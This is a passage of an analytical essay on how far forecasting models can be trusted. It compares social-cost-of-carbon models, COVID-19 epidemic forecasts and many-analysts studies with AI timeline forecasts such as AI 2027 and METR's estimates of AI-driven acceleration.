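These figures assume that every country adopts the policies the planner would choose. With current policies, the standard figure is $66. Barrage and Nordhaus found that several other recent models give similar results at the same discount rate. Much of the disagreement about the final figure is therefore about how to weigh the future.

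### Four administrations, four prices

In 2010 a working group of US agencies averaged the results of the DICE, FUND and PAGE models and got a central estimate of $21 for the damage done by emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide. The official figure has since changed from one administration to the next.

| Administration | Dollars per tonne | Main choices |
|---|---|---|
| Obama | 21 at first, later 42 | Worldwide damage, 3% discount rate |
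| Trump, first term | less than 5 | Damage inside the United States only, discount rates up to 7% |
| Biden | 51, later 190 | Worldwide damage, discount rate cut from 3% to about 2% |
| Trump, second term | none | Agencies told to leave the figure out |

The journalist Lisa Friedman reported the drop from $42 to less than $5. Climate science had not changed nearly that much in a few years. The later rise owed more to research. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (Rennert and colleagues, 2022) updated every part of the calculation and got an average of $185, with a 90% range of $44 to $413. But cutting the discount rate from 3% to 2% is enough to double the figure in DICE, which would account for about half of the rise from $51 to $190.

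President Trump ordered a change of policy on the social cost of carbon on the first day of his second term. In *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (2025), Jeffrey Clark, then the White House's acting head of regulation, repeated the order's complaint that the calculation had "a poor basis in empirical science". *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* (Chemnick, 2025) reported that agencies could put a money value on climate damage only where a statute plainly required it. According to Argus Media, the budget office justified the limit by saying the uncertainties "are too great".

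A month later the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to repeal limits on carbon pollution from power plants. Its analysis put no money value on the extra emissions, Chemnick reported in *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor* (2025). In February 2026 the agency also withdrew its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, the legal basis for its main climate rules. Environmentalists and Democrats promised to sue, Guillén reported in *Trump guts basis for climate regulation* (2026).

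An analysis that adds up a regulation's costs in dollars but gives its climate benefit no value treats that benefit as zero, which is well outside Rennert and colleagues' range. The wide uncertainty is a good reason to distrust $190 as an exact figure, but it doesn't justify using zero instead.

### Is the damage function a guess?

The harshest academic critic of these models is Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT. In *Climate Change Policy* (2013), he called them close to useless for analysing policy. He objected that modellers choose the discount rate arbitrarily, that their descriptions of climate damage are "completely ad hoc, with no theoretical or empirical foundation", and that the models give no information about a catastrophe. In *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (2015), he added that the precision of the results is illusory and can mislead policymakers. He thinks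 Monte Carlo simulation doesn't solve this problem, because nobody knows the right distributions for the inputs either.

DICE's documentation partly supports the charge that its damage estimates have "no empirical foundation". Of the 3.1% loss at 3 °C, 1.6 points come from published studies and 1.0 from a study of tipping points. The other 0.5 is Barrage and Nordhaus's allowance for damage the research has missed. The published studies mostly omit extreme weather, lost species and social unrest. Still, the charge seems too strong for warming of 2 or 3 °C, where there are studies to average. It is much fairer for 6 °C, where there is almost no evidence and the result depends on the shape of the curve.

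Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, proposed a different curve in 2012. It closely matches DICE at 3 °C of warming but rises much faster after that, because he assumed that 6 °C would halve the world's output.

| Warming | DICE-2023 | DICE with higher damages | Weitzman's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 °C | 3.1% | 9% | 3% |
| 4.5 °C | 7% | 20% | 15% |
| 6 °C | 12% | 36% | 50% |

If there is a 95% chance of 3 °C of warming and a 5% chance of 6 °C, the unlikely case accounts for about a sixth of the average loss with the DICE curve and almost half with Weitzman's. The two curves agree wherever there are data, as the exponential and superexponential curves for AI time horizons roughly do.

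Weitzman had already made a more radical argument in 2009. Scientists can't rule out that the climate is far more sensitive to carbon dioxide than they think, and the probability of extreme warming may shrink only slowly as the warming gets larger. If consumption could then fall towards zero, and if the formula for welfare treats that as infinitely bad, the expected loss is infinite, however small the probability. Nordhaus replied that the result depends on both of these assumptions, and that the world could learn about extreme warming and respond before the worst happened. His reply avoids the infinite loss, but a cost-benefit analysis can still depend mostly on a part of the distribution that nobody has observed.

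In the 2023 working paper on DICE, Barrage and Nordhaus warn that they fitted the damage formula only to warming of 1 to 4 °C. They argue that the model's scenarios stay within that range for the first hundred years. That is true of DICE's central path, which uses a single middle value for the climate's sensitivity, but Weitzman was worried about the other possible values.

They also argue that a model doesn't have to copy reality to be useful. A small model can show the trade-off between consumption today and consumption later, and it is simple enough for modellers to vary all its inputs together. Pindyck instead asked experts directly how likely a severe economic loss is and how large a cut in emissions would prevent it. In 2019 he reported that their answers implied a price of $200 a tonne or more, or $80 to $100 if he dropped extreme answers and kept only the confident experts. Although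 he criticised the models, he arrived at a higher price than the government was using, and he never thought that ignorance justified doing nothing.

### What an old climate model got right

DICE is over thirty years old, so its first projections can be compared with what happened. Barrage and Nordhaus's working paper compares the 1992 version's projections for 2015 with the current model's figures for that year.

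| 2015 | Projected in 1992 | Current figure |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide in the air (parts per million) | 399 | 402 |
| Warming since 1765 | 1.17 °C | 1.15 °C |
| Industrial emissions (billion tonnes) | 42.3 | 36.5 |
| World output (trillion 2019 dollars) | 41.9 | 118.3 |

Barrage and Nordhaus call the history of the output projections "a complete disaster". Much of the gap comes from a change in how economists convert currencies, but the 1992 model also assumed much slower long-run growth. PCHES's *Evolution of modeling of the economics of global warming*, a summary of a 2018 study by Nordhaus, explains the contrast by noting that scientists already understood the physical processes fairly well in the early 1990s. Economists had no comparable theory for predicting growth a century ahead.

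Nordhaus also compared the size of the revisions with the model's estimated uncertainty. Between the 1992 and 2016 versions, projected output in 2100 moved by about one standard deviation and projected warming by about 1.2. This suggests the error ranges were roughly the right size. But he estimated those ranges with the 2008 and 2016 versions, after much of the error was known.

### A near-zero division and a retracted paper

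Some of the trouble came from plain mistakes. The economists Richard Tol and David Anthoff built FUND, one of the three models behind the official US figure. It estimated the effect of warming on farming with a curve that rises until warming reaches an ideal amount and then falls, returning to zero at twice that amount. FUND scaled the curve to match a published estimate at one benchmark level of warming.

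If a run drew an ideal equal to half the benchmark, the curve had to be zero where it was supposed to match the estimate, so the formula divided by zero. Draws close to that value produced enormous gains or losses. A distribution built this way has no mean, so the average would never settle, however many runs were added.

Frank Ackerman and Charles Munitz published this criticism in 2012. Ackerman's *Costs of Inaction*, for the Center for Progressive Reform, breaks down FUND's estimate of $6 a tonne under the government's assumptions. Heating and cooling added $8, farming subtracted $6, and everything else, from storms to disease, added $4. For South America, the 95% range for the ideal farming temperature extended 17 °C above and below the historical level. Quick fixes to the farming formulas would have raised the total by $10 to $16, more than the original estimate.

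Anthoff and Tol published a reply, but the next version of FUND was already due to remove the division problem. According to Ackerman's *The Tol controversy*, the journal refused Tol's request for a retraction or correction, and Tol accused Ackerman of libel in letters to Ackerman's employers. Dozens of economists, including Nordhaus, signed a statement calling the article legitimate. Ackerman and Munitz published a second critique in 2016. Tol answered in *Debating climate economics* that their concerns were not new and that they had repeated old mistakes, but he also listed improvements to FUND that they had prompted.

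More recent damage estimates have had problems too. In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research estimated in *Nature* that climate change would leave the world's income 19% lower by 2049 than it would otherwise be. Critics then found that the result depended heavily on faulty data for one country, Uzbekistan. Without Uzbekistan, the projected loss in 2100 under high emissions fell from 62% to 23%. The loss in DICE at similar warming would be about 7%.

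The authors told Retraction Watch (2025) that they broadly agreed with the criticisms. That August they had released corrected results with a new mid-century estimate of 17%, described in PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025). *Nature* decided that the changes were too large for a correction. PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) announced the retraction in December and a plan to resubmit.

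By then the estimate had influenced financial supervisors, as Bloomberg's *Climate Study Widely Used by Central Banks Retracted Over Errors* (2025) reported, and a network of central banks had just rebuilt its climate scenarios around it. EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken* defends the field by arguing that a dispute over the size of the damage doesn't remove the threat. That is fair, and critics found the error within about sixteen months, but the central banks had adopted the estimate before anyone had independently tested it.

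### The epidemic that people prevented

On 16 March 2020 a team led by the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson at Imperial College London published a study known as Report 9. The team used CovidSim, an agent-based simulation that places individual people in households, schools and workplaces and spreads the virus among them. They assumed that each infected person would at first infect about 2.4 others and that 0.9% of infected people would die.

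"Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand", published by Imperial College London on 16 March 2020, projected that if nobody took any measures or changed their behaviour, 81% of people would catch the virus, and about 510,000 would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. The British figure can be roughly checked by hand: if 81% of 65 million people catch the virus and 0.9% of them die, there are about 470,000 deaths. In the model, isolating the sick and shielding the old would halve the deaths but still overwhelm hospitals. Only much stricter measures, kept up for most of the time until a vaccine arrived, would hold deaths in Britain to the tens of thousands or fewer. Britain locked down a week later.

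The figure of 510,000 deaths was a scenario, although people have often cited it as a failed forecast. It described what would happen if people did not react to the epidemic, which the report called unlikely. A forecast would have given the probability of different outcomes, taking into account how people would respond. If a frightening scenario persuades people to change the conditions it assumes, the deaths it describes won't occur, so the number of people who died in 2020 can't show whether the 510,000 was right.

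Researchers can still test the model by giving it the measures that people actually took. Ken Rice and colleagues did this later in 2020 and found that CovidSim would have predicted British deaths well if the team had assumed that each person infected about 3.5 others. They chose 3.5 with hindsight, so the match is weak evidence for the model, but it identifies an important error in the input. With about six and a half days between one infection and the next, three weeks of unchecked growth multiplies infections roughly 17-fold if each person infects 2.4 others, as Report 9 assumed, and 57-fold if each infects 3.5. Report 9, which was criticised as alarmist, therefore overestimated how much time the government had to act.

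Wouter Edeling and colleagues (2021) examined all 940 of CovidSim's inputs and found 19 that mattered most. The model could amplify uncertainty in these inputs by up to 300% in its predicted deaths. Even when the team varied them, the simulation did not match the recorded deaths well. They concluded that putting ranges on the inputs isn't enough, because the model's structure and the choice of scenario are uncertain too. Report 9 included results for several infection rates and several triggers for the measures, but it gave no overall probability for any result, so ministers could not see how uncertain the numbers were.

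### A curve that had to come down

The White House cited a much simpler model from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington. The first version, in March 2020, fitted a bell-shaped curve to daily deaths rather than simulating infections. It used places such as Wuhan, where the first wave had already peaked, to estimate when deaths would peak elsewhere.

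A bell curve falls as fast as it rises, so the chosen shape guaranteed a forecast that the epidemic would soon be nearly over. The institute's first forecast was about 81,000 American deaths by the summer, with a 95% range of 38,000 to 162,000. In early April it lowered the forecast to about 60,000, a number the country passed before the end of the month. Deaths in most states fell much more slowly than they had risen. Roman Marchant and colleagues found that the next day's deaths in a state fell outside the model's 95% range as much as 70% of the time.

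In May the institute switched to a model that simulates infections and more than doubled its forecast for the summer. The earlier model's formula, rather than the early data, had determined how its curve ended, as with the logistic curves that some forecasters fit to AI benchmarks.

### Scoring the forecasters together

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub provides the best evidence on how well such models predict. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a university laboratory in Massachusetts set it up in April 2020. According to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*, it collected forecasts from more than 90 teams. Each team submitted ranges as well as best guesses, in the same format and before the outcome was known. The CDC published a combined forecast every week.

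In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) scored 28 models' forecasts of weekly deaths over 79 weeks. Their baseline assumed that next week's deaths would equal last week's. They used a score similar to the continuous ranked probability score, where lower is better.

| Forecast | Error relative to the baseline | How often the 95% range contained the outcome |
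|---|---|---|
| Combined forecast | 0.61 | 90% |
| Best single model (UMass-MechBayes) | 0.63 | 93% |
| IHME's later model | 0.79 | 59% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 88% |
| Least accurate model | 3.17 | 87% |

Nine of the models did no better than the baseline. Three gave 95% ranges so narrow that the outcome fell inside them only about a third of the time. Using more kinds of data didn't guarantee a better score, and the best models included some that simulated infection and some that fitted statistical curves. Colonna, Nane and colleagues (2022), in *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA*, tested 22 models on 2021 data and found that a model with good best guesses did not necessarily have good ranges.

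The combined forecast was hardly better than the best single model, but nobody knew in advance which model that would be. For a given state and week, the combined forecast was the most accurate less often than any other model, but it ranked in the top half more than three-quarters of the time. It was also the only forecast that beat the baseline in every state and territory.

Forecasts of COVID-19 deaths quickly became less accurate the further ahead they were made. Error was about 76% higher at four weeks than at one week. For the two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state, error at 20 weeks was 2.9 to 4 times as large as at one week, mostly because they underestimated how far deaths could rise again. The models also tended to predict too few deaths while a wave was growing and too many while it was shrinking. In some waves, even the combined forecast's 95% range contained the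 outcome less than 80% of the time.

Cramer and colleagues warn against judging forecasters only on these turning points, because that would reward anyone who constantly predicts dramatic change. They also found that teams struggled to distinguish forecasts from scenarios. The Hub asked for forecasts that allowed for every possible change in policy and behaviour, but most teams assumed a particular course of events, and only seven of the 28 models explicitly assumed that people's distancing would change. Forecasts can also alter the behaviour they predict, although this matters less over a few weeks than it did for Report 9.

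### What carries over to AI

Cramer and colleagues could tell good models from bad ones because they could check forecasts against new outcomes every week in 55 places. AI forecasters can build a similar record only on quantities that change every few months, such as benchmark scores and revenue. Their forecasts of a milestone like the Automated Coder are closer to estimates of the social cost of carbon, a quantity nobody ever observes.

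Accuracy also depends on how well the mechanism is understood. DICE did best on temperature, where physics constrains the answer, and worst on economic growth. AI forecasts seem to follow a similar pattern. *AI 2027* was mostly on schedule for computing power, which depends on orders for chips and buildings, but it was less accurate about uplift. The formulas that turn effective compute into research ability resemble DICE's damage function, since forecasters have to extend them far beyond the data. Even a known mechanism doesn't guarantee a reliable forecast. Epidemiologists knew how infections spread, but people's behaviour still made their forecasts unreliable within months. An intelligence explosion would also be a turning point, the kind of event that the COVID-19 models predicted worst.

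Shared scoring would be the easiest practice for AI forecasters to copy. Several groups could forecast the same quantities for the next quarter, with ranges, publish the forecasts in a public archive, and score them against a baseline that continues the current trend. They would have to state whether they were allowing for a deliberate slowdown, which the AI Futures Project now leaves out of its forecasts. Otherwise, if a government limited training runs because of the forecasts and superintelligence didn't arrive on schedule, critics would count that as an error, as they did when fewer people died of COVID-19 than Report 9 had projected for an epidemic without interventions.

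Averaging AI forecasts would probably help less than averaging COVID-19 forecasts did, because the main AI models share inputs and formulas. There may also be little time to build a track record. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in late 2027, as several of the November methods suggest, a project that began now could complete only three or four quarterly rounds before then.

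## How do modellers' choices and precise-looking numbers mislead?

Scoring forecasts against outcomes would eventually expose a modeller who chooses inputs badly, but AI forecasters may get only a few chances to be scored, so readers have to judge a forecast partly by the choices behind it. A modeller decides which data to include, where a trend starts, which curve to fit, how wide to make each range and when to stop adjusting the model. Each decision usually has several defensible options, but a published forecast normally shows the result of only one set of choices.

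Even the three-input forecast leaves a lot of room. Somebody has defended each of the values below.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present uplift | 1.2x (METR's developer experiment) | 2x (Kokotajlo) | 4x (Anthropic's staff survey) |
| Doubling time | 3.5 months (Anthropic's staff surveys) | 5 months (Kokotajlo) | 7 months (METR's survey of technical workers) |
| Target uplift | 20x (Kokotajlo) | | 32x (full AI Futures Model) |

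The inputs can be combined in 18 ways. Starting from August 2026, the combinations give dates for the Automated Coder from May 2027 to November 2030, with four in 2027, eight in 2028 and six later. A forecaster who wanted an early date could pick inputs that produce one and cite a source for each. An honest forecaster who trusts Anthropic's staff more than METR's experiment could pick the same inputs.

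Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn (2011) measured how badly this kind of freedom can mislead by simulating psychology experiments with no real effect. The analyst could choose between two outcome measures, recruit more participants after looking at the data, adjust for gender, or drop one of the experimental conditions. An analyst who used all four options found a statistically significant effect 61% of the time, when the usual test should find one 5% of the time.

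### Many teams, one dataset

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn et al. (2018) gave 29 teams the same records and asked whether football referees are more likely to show red cards to players with dark skin. The teams' estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no difference. The median was 1.31, meaning 31% higher odds of a red card for players with dark skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The teams adjusted for 21 different combinations of other factors.

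The extremes exaggerate the disagreement, since the team that reported 2.93 gave an interval from about 0.1 to 79. Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, also argued that the question was unclear, so the teams answered different questions. When they fixed one precise question and reanalysed the data, the results fell within a narrow range.

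Nate Breznau and colleagues (2022) found a wider spread when they asked 73 teams to use the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams ran 1,253 statistical models. About 25% of the results were significantly negative, 17% were significantly positive, and the rest were compatible with no effect. The researchers recorded every decision they could identify in each team's work, but these decisions explained less than 5% of the variation in the results.

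These teams all started from the same data. AI forecasters also choose their data and have to guess some inputs that nobody can measure, so their results can differ even more.

### One graph, several trend lines

METR's 1.9x estimate for Anthropic's benchmark scores has a 95% interval of 1.5x to 2.8x, but its alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x. The alternative estimates can fall outside the interval because it accounts only for noise in the data, not for the analyst's choices.

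On the forum LessWrong, dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's graph in several ways. The table combines some of these versions with other estimates.

| Version | New slope compared with the old one |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9x |
| Before the latest internal models were available | about 1.7x |
| All developers' models | 1.4x |
| A jump when the Mythos models arrive, then a steeper line | 1.63x |
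| The same, with the steeper line starting ten weeks later | 1.69x |
| Without the Mythos models | about 2.3x |

The last figure assumes the same earlier trend as METR's, about 15 points a year. Without Mythos, the recent scores rise by 34.8 points a year, while the Mythos line rises by only 27 to 29. If both trends continued, the lower line would soon cross the higher one, so one of them has to change. dprkay suggests the smaller models are catching up because Anthropic can now train them on Mythos's output. If so, the 34.8-point trend, the steepest in the table, is the least likely to continue.

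In METR's graph, two straight lines meet in October 2025, so a reader naturally sees a change of pace on that date. A version without the lines shows only the points and their wide error bars, which would also fit a jump or a gradual curve. dprkay thought that METR's lines framed the data strongly, but did not accuse METR of bad faith, since Anthropic had stopped it from publishing most of its other evidence. dprkay reached a conclusion fairly close to METR's, estimating that progress is now about twice as fast as before but was nearer 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026.

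The date of a break in the trend also depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds a 90% acceleration in April 2024 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and a 40% acceleration in October 2024 on METR's time horizons. A modeller who extends the trend since the speed-up can start from either date.

Time horizons also depend on similar choices, especially for the best models, because few of the test tasks are long enough to challenge them. A March 2026 note by a METR researcher reports how much the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, officially 11 hours 59 minutes, changes under other reasonable analyses. Leaving out the public tasks cuts it to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because Opus 4.6 did very well on a few of them. (Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.) Capping the longest tasks at eight hours lowers the horizons of recent models by 10–15%, and fitting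 other curves lowers them by up to 35%.

In one test in the note, the researcher changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. The model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better. Occasional failures on easy tasks make METR's curve slope gently. Without them, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

Most of the changes in the note shorten the 50% horizon, but some reasonable choices lengthen it. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts at the tasks raises horizons by 28–47%. METR's interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 to 66 hours, is wide enough to contain all of these results.

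### How much does motive matter?

The AI Futures Project has admitted that it may be biased towards its existing views, and Lifland saw the simple formula's result before he set his uplift inputs. When the group added two new methods in August 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved by only about seven months and Lifland's by about five. Shifts this small could mean that their earlier forecasts were good or that they unconsciously steered the new methods towards the old answers, and an outsider can't tell which.

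There is evidence that the modellers did not deliberately steer their results. In December 2025 Kokotajlo mostly followed a corrected model whose dates were later than the ones he believed, and in November 2026 the group disclosed that its own model had given METR's result a probability below 4%. People protecting a conclusion would probably have kept quiet about both.

Studies in which many teams analysed the same data suggest that results can vary widely even when motive plays no part. Silberzahn et al. found that analysts' prior beliefs did not explain the differences in their results, and Breznau and colleagues found that beliefs barely predicted results. But when George Borjas and Breznau later reanalysed the immigration data, they found that teams whose members favoured immigration tended to estimate more positive effects, and teams that opposed it more negative ones. Motive seems to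 shift results somewhat, but ordinary differences in judgement seem to cause much more of the spread.

Even a forecaster with no preferred outcome is likely to check implausible results more closely than plausible ones. titotal found the missing subtraction in the *AI 2027* model because running the model backwards gave an absurd result. The fault that made METR's result look so unlikely had produced plausible dates, so nobody looked for it.

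Some modellers openly adjust their results after seeing them. In August the model gave Halstead a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. That was reasonable, because a model's output doesn't account for its unknown faults, and readers could see both sets of numbers. If Halstead had instead widened the inputs until the model gave 60%, that figure would have looked like a calculation rather than Halstead's judgement.

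Outside evaluators have incentives too. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment from Anthropic but disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a role at the company and declined a job offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that criticising Anthropic's redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Anthropic has incentives to report both higher and lower figures. A company about to sell shares gains from appearing to speed up. But Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which Cotra describes as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. Crossing it is serious for a company that has promised caution, so Anthropic has a reason to report a figure below two. Knowing that someone has a motive is therefore a poor way to guess the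 direction of an error.

### Safeguards

Particle physicists often add a secret number to their results and remove it only when the analysis is final, so that nobody can steer towards an expected answer. AI forecasters could do something similar by recording their inputs, with a timestamp, before they see the model's forecast. This works best for complicated models, because with only three inputs anyone can tell that a shorter doubling time means an earlier arrival, and most people can roughly work out the date in their head.

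Someone other than the modeller can also supply the inputs, ideally without knowing how the model will use them. FutureSearch did this for part of *AI 2027* and got much later dates than Lifland and Jurkovic. This offers less protection if the outsiders rely on the same few surveys as everyone else.

Two opposing teams would test modellers' choices more directly. One would look for the earliest date it could defend with a given model and the other for the latest, and each would then attack the other's inputs. titotal and the AI Futures Project did some of this in their exchange, but only after *AI 2027* had already made an impression on readers. Outsiders cannot do the same for METR's assessment of Anthropic while most of the important evidence is redacted.

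The easiest safeguard is to publish every version, as the METR researcher's note does for time horizons and the 18 dates above do for the three-input forecast. The share of versions that give a result isn't the probability of that result, though. Four of the 18 dates fall in 2027, but that doesn't make the chance of 2027 22%, because some combinations of inputs are much less plausible than others and adding another low estimate of uplift would change the share.

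Modellers can rule out some versions of a model by testing how well each predicts data withheld from the fit. In the METR researcher's comparison, a curve with the same slope for every AI model predicted withheld results best, which is a reason to prefer it to METR's usual curve. The test can't always identify the best version, since the four growth curves in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* scored almost equally well.

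### Exact numbers and vague words

False precision means stating a number more exactly than the evidence supports. "11 hours 59 minutes" is an example, since the evidence only shows that the horizon was probably between a few hours and a few days. The three-input forecast has a 90% range of 11 to 38 months, which justifies "mid-2028" but not "May 2028". The exact month is still useful for reproducing the calculation or comparing two versions of it.

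Rounding can also mislead when an estimate is near a threshold, because a statement that is accurate about the central estimate can hide that the true figure could easily be on the other side. Anthropic said publicly in August that the speed-up from AI had not yet reached a factor of two, which was true of its central estimate. But according to Brinsa, the company wrote in the private version that the true figure could plausibly be above two, although it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

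Replacing numbers with words doesn't solve the problem. Sherman Kent, an American intelligence official, helped write a 1951 report that called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". He later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser (2017) tested the common worry that exact probabilities make decision makers reckless. In their experiments with national security professionals, people who read numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions than people who read verbal ones, and more interested in gathering further information. But professionals who estimated the probabilities themselves became more overconfident when they used numbers, especially those who were bad at estimating.

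Admitting uncertainty reduces trust less than many communicators fear. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Readers who saw a figure with a numerical range trusted it and its source almost as much as readers who saw the figure alone. A verbal warning that the number might be higher or lower reduced trust more. The experiments used facts, such as migration statistics. A range around a forecast of AI is itself partly a guess, and nobody has shown that readers understand this difference.

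### The year in the title

The year in the title of *AI 2027* was its authors' most likely year, but many readers took it for their median. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the website correcting this in November 2025, more than seven months after publication.

The most likely year in a forecast can differ from the median year. Suppose a forecaster gives superhuman AI a 12% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 16% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 40% later or never. The most likely single year is 2027, but the median is 2029, and the forecaster thinks there is a 68% chance that superhuman AI will not arrive by the end of 2027.

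One reader, quoted in *Comments on AI 2027*, objected that if the forecasters' own medians were right, events would appear to refute the warning just before people needed it. The reply was that each of the people who made the timelines forecast considered 2027 roughly the most likely year. That is a fair defence of the scenario, which had to be set in some year, but it is a weak defence of the title, because few readers know that the most likely year and the median can differ.

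Caveats also get lost when people retell a finding. The subtitle of Cotra's post about METR's assessment is "if acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". This is accurate, but a hurried reader will probably forget "if" and "naive".

### Rewriting a result

The bare output of the three-input forecast is "AI will take over coding at a leading AI company in May 2028". A modeller who believed the ranges in the six-line Squiggle model could write this instead:

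> As of August 2026, we think a leading AI company will probably reach the point, around mid-2028, where it would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. We put a 5% chance on this happening before July 2027 and a 5% chance on it happening after October 2029. We assume that the gain from AI keeps doubling at a steady rate and that nobody deliberately slows development. We based the five-month doubling time on surveys of one company's staff and adjusted it by judgement. The speed-up needed to reach that point is a guess. With a doubling time of 3.5 months the date would be late 2027, and with seven months it would be early 2029. Our range does not allow for the possibility that the formula is wrong.

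The date of the forecast matters because later readers will have newer data, and the definition matters because "take over coding" could mean many things. Readers who disagree about the most important input can use the two alternative doubling times to find a different answer without running the model. Modellers are most tempted to leave out the last sentence, because including it means admitting that the true chance of a date outside the range is more than 10%.

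Most people will never read past the first sentence, so it has to be accurate on its own. It therefore gives the rounded median, not the most likely month. The conditions can be stated briefly. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarised METR's assessment in three paragraphs that included the 1.1x to 2.9x range, the 1.4x figure for all developers and the redactions, and still said plainly that he thought the finding was significant.

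## Do explicit models improve judgment about AI's future?

Even a carefully worded forecast leaves readers to decide whether to act on it. The AI Futures Project and titotal disagree more deeply about whether to act on such forecasts than about any bug in the *AI 2027* timelines model.

titotal wants a model to have a strong theoretical justification, or to match existing data, before anyone bases decisions on it, and thinks the *AI 2027* model had neither. titotal has nothing against rough models as an intellectual exercise. The objection is to people who present them as rigorous research, and to readers who change their lives because of them, as titotal has seen some do. titotal declined to offer a rival forecast, since a yearly forecast would only make people overconfident, and recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty.

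The AI Futures Project replied that people can't avoid acting on some view of timing. Lifland's example is law school, which costs a lot at the start and pays off over a career. A student who ignores AI is in effect betting that it won't change legal work for a long time, and one who avoids long commitments is betting that it might do so soon. He argues that intuition is the only alternative to modelling, and that combining the two is better than using intuition alone. His impression is that his models are far superior to the intuitive numbers he used to mostly rely on.

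Some invented figures show how good the model has to be. Suppose the degree costs $300,000 in fees and lost pay and then adds $50,000 a year to the student's income. A student who starts in 2026 would recover the cost in 2035, after three years of study and six of work. The corrections to the *AI 2027* model's time-horizon method moved its median from 2027 to 2029. Both years are long before 2035, so the error hardly matters to this student. It matters more whether an AI that can replace programmers will soon replace junior lawyers too, and the timelines model doesn't cover that.

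Lifland agrees with titotal that plans should be robust to extreme uncertainty, but he thinks the advice means little without numbers. Two people could both call themselves extremely uncertain and still disagree widely about the chance of AGI within nine years. Someone who thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in each of the next 1,000 years would put that chance at 0.9%, and for them, going to law school probably makes sense. Someone who gives even modest weight to the views of AI company heads might put it at 20% or more.

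Mowshowitz combines the two approaches. He rejects plans that would fail if superintelligence arrives in 2027 and plans that have no fallback if it doesn't. But some choices don't allow a compromise. Someone who wants to influence AI policy within three years should probably take a government job now, while someone with thirty years would do better to spend several of them becoming an expert. Doing half of each could work badly in both cases, so the person needs at least a rough probability for each timeline.

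titotal's standard also seems too strict if it applies only to models, because an intuitive forecast has no validation either. The stronger part of the criticism is that formulas and charts can give a guess more authority than it deserves. Nobody has measured whether reading *AI 2027* left people with more accurate beliefs. Most forecasters have since moved towards earlier dates, so readers who did so in 2025 may turn out to have been right, but perhaps for bad reasons.

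### Breaking an estimate into parts

Psychologists and forecasting researchers have tested some of the methods modellers use. In 1975 J. Scott Armstrong, William Denniston and Matt Gordon asked 151 people to estimate quantities such as how many packs of Polaroid film Americans had used in 1970. About half answered directly. The others answered a series of easier questions, such as how many people lived in the country, and the researchers calculated the final estimates from their answers. These estimates were more accurate than the direct ones, especially on subjects people knew little about.

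Later work found that the method can also make estimates worse. *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) first reanalysed two published studies. Breaking the estimate into factors to be multiplied helped on nine problems whose answers were extreme and very uncertain, but not on six others. New experiments with 10 problems, 280 people and 1,078 estimates showed the same pattern, and on problems without such answers, the method often reduced accuracy.

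Suppose a person's direct guess at a huge number is typically wrong by a factor of 10, but the person can estimate each of three factors to within a factor of 2. If the three errors are unrelated, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 3.3. But if the direct guess was already within a factor of 2, splitting it into three such estimates makes the error larger. If all three estimates are too high or all too low by a factor of 2, the product is wrong by a factor of 8.

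This research supports some AI models more than others. Cotra's anchors go up to 10⁴¹ operations, and nobody has reliable intuitions about numbers that large. The three-input forecast gives a wait of 21 months, which is uncertain but not extreme, and Kokotajlo could have guessed it directly. Splitting the estimate into parts helps only if he knows the parts better than the whole. That is plausible for the present uplift, which people can measure, but doubtful for the uplift of an Automated Coder. The experiments also used questions with answers in reference books, so they are weak evidence of how people estimate something that hasn't happened.

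### Formulas against experts

In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl collected about twenty studies in which experts and formulas had both predicted outcomes such as success in training or a return to crime. The formulas did at least as well as the experts in all but one. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such studies and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were clearly more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts in 6% to 16%, with the rest roughly tied.

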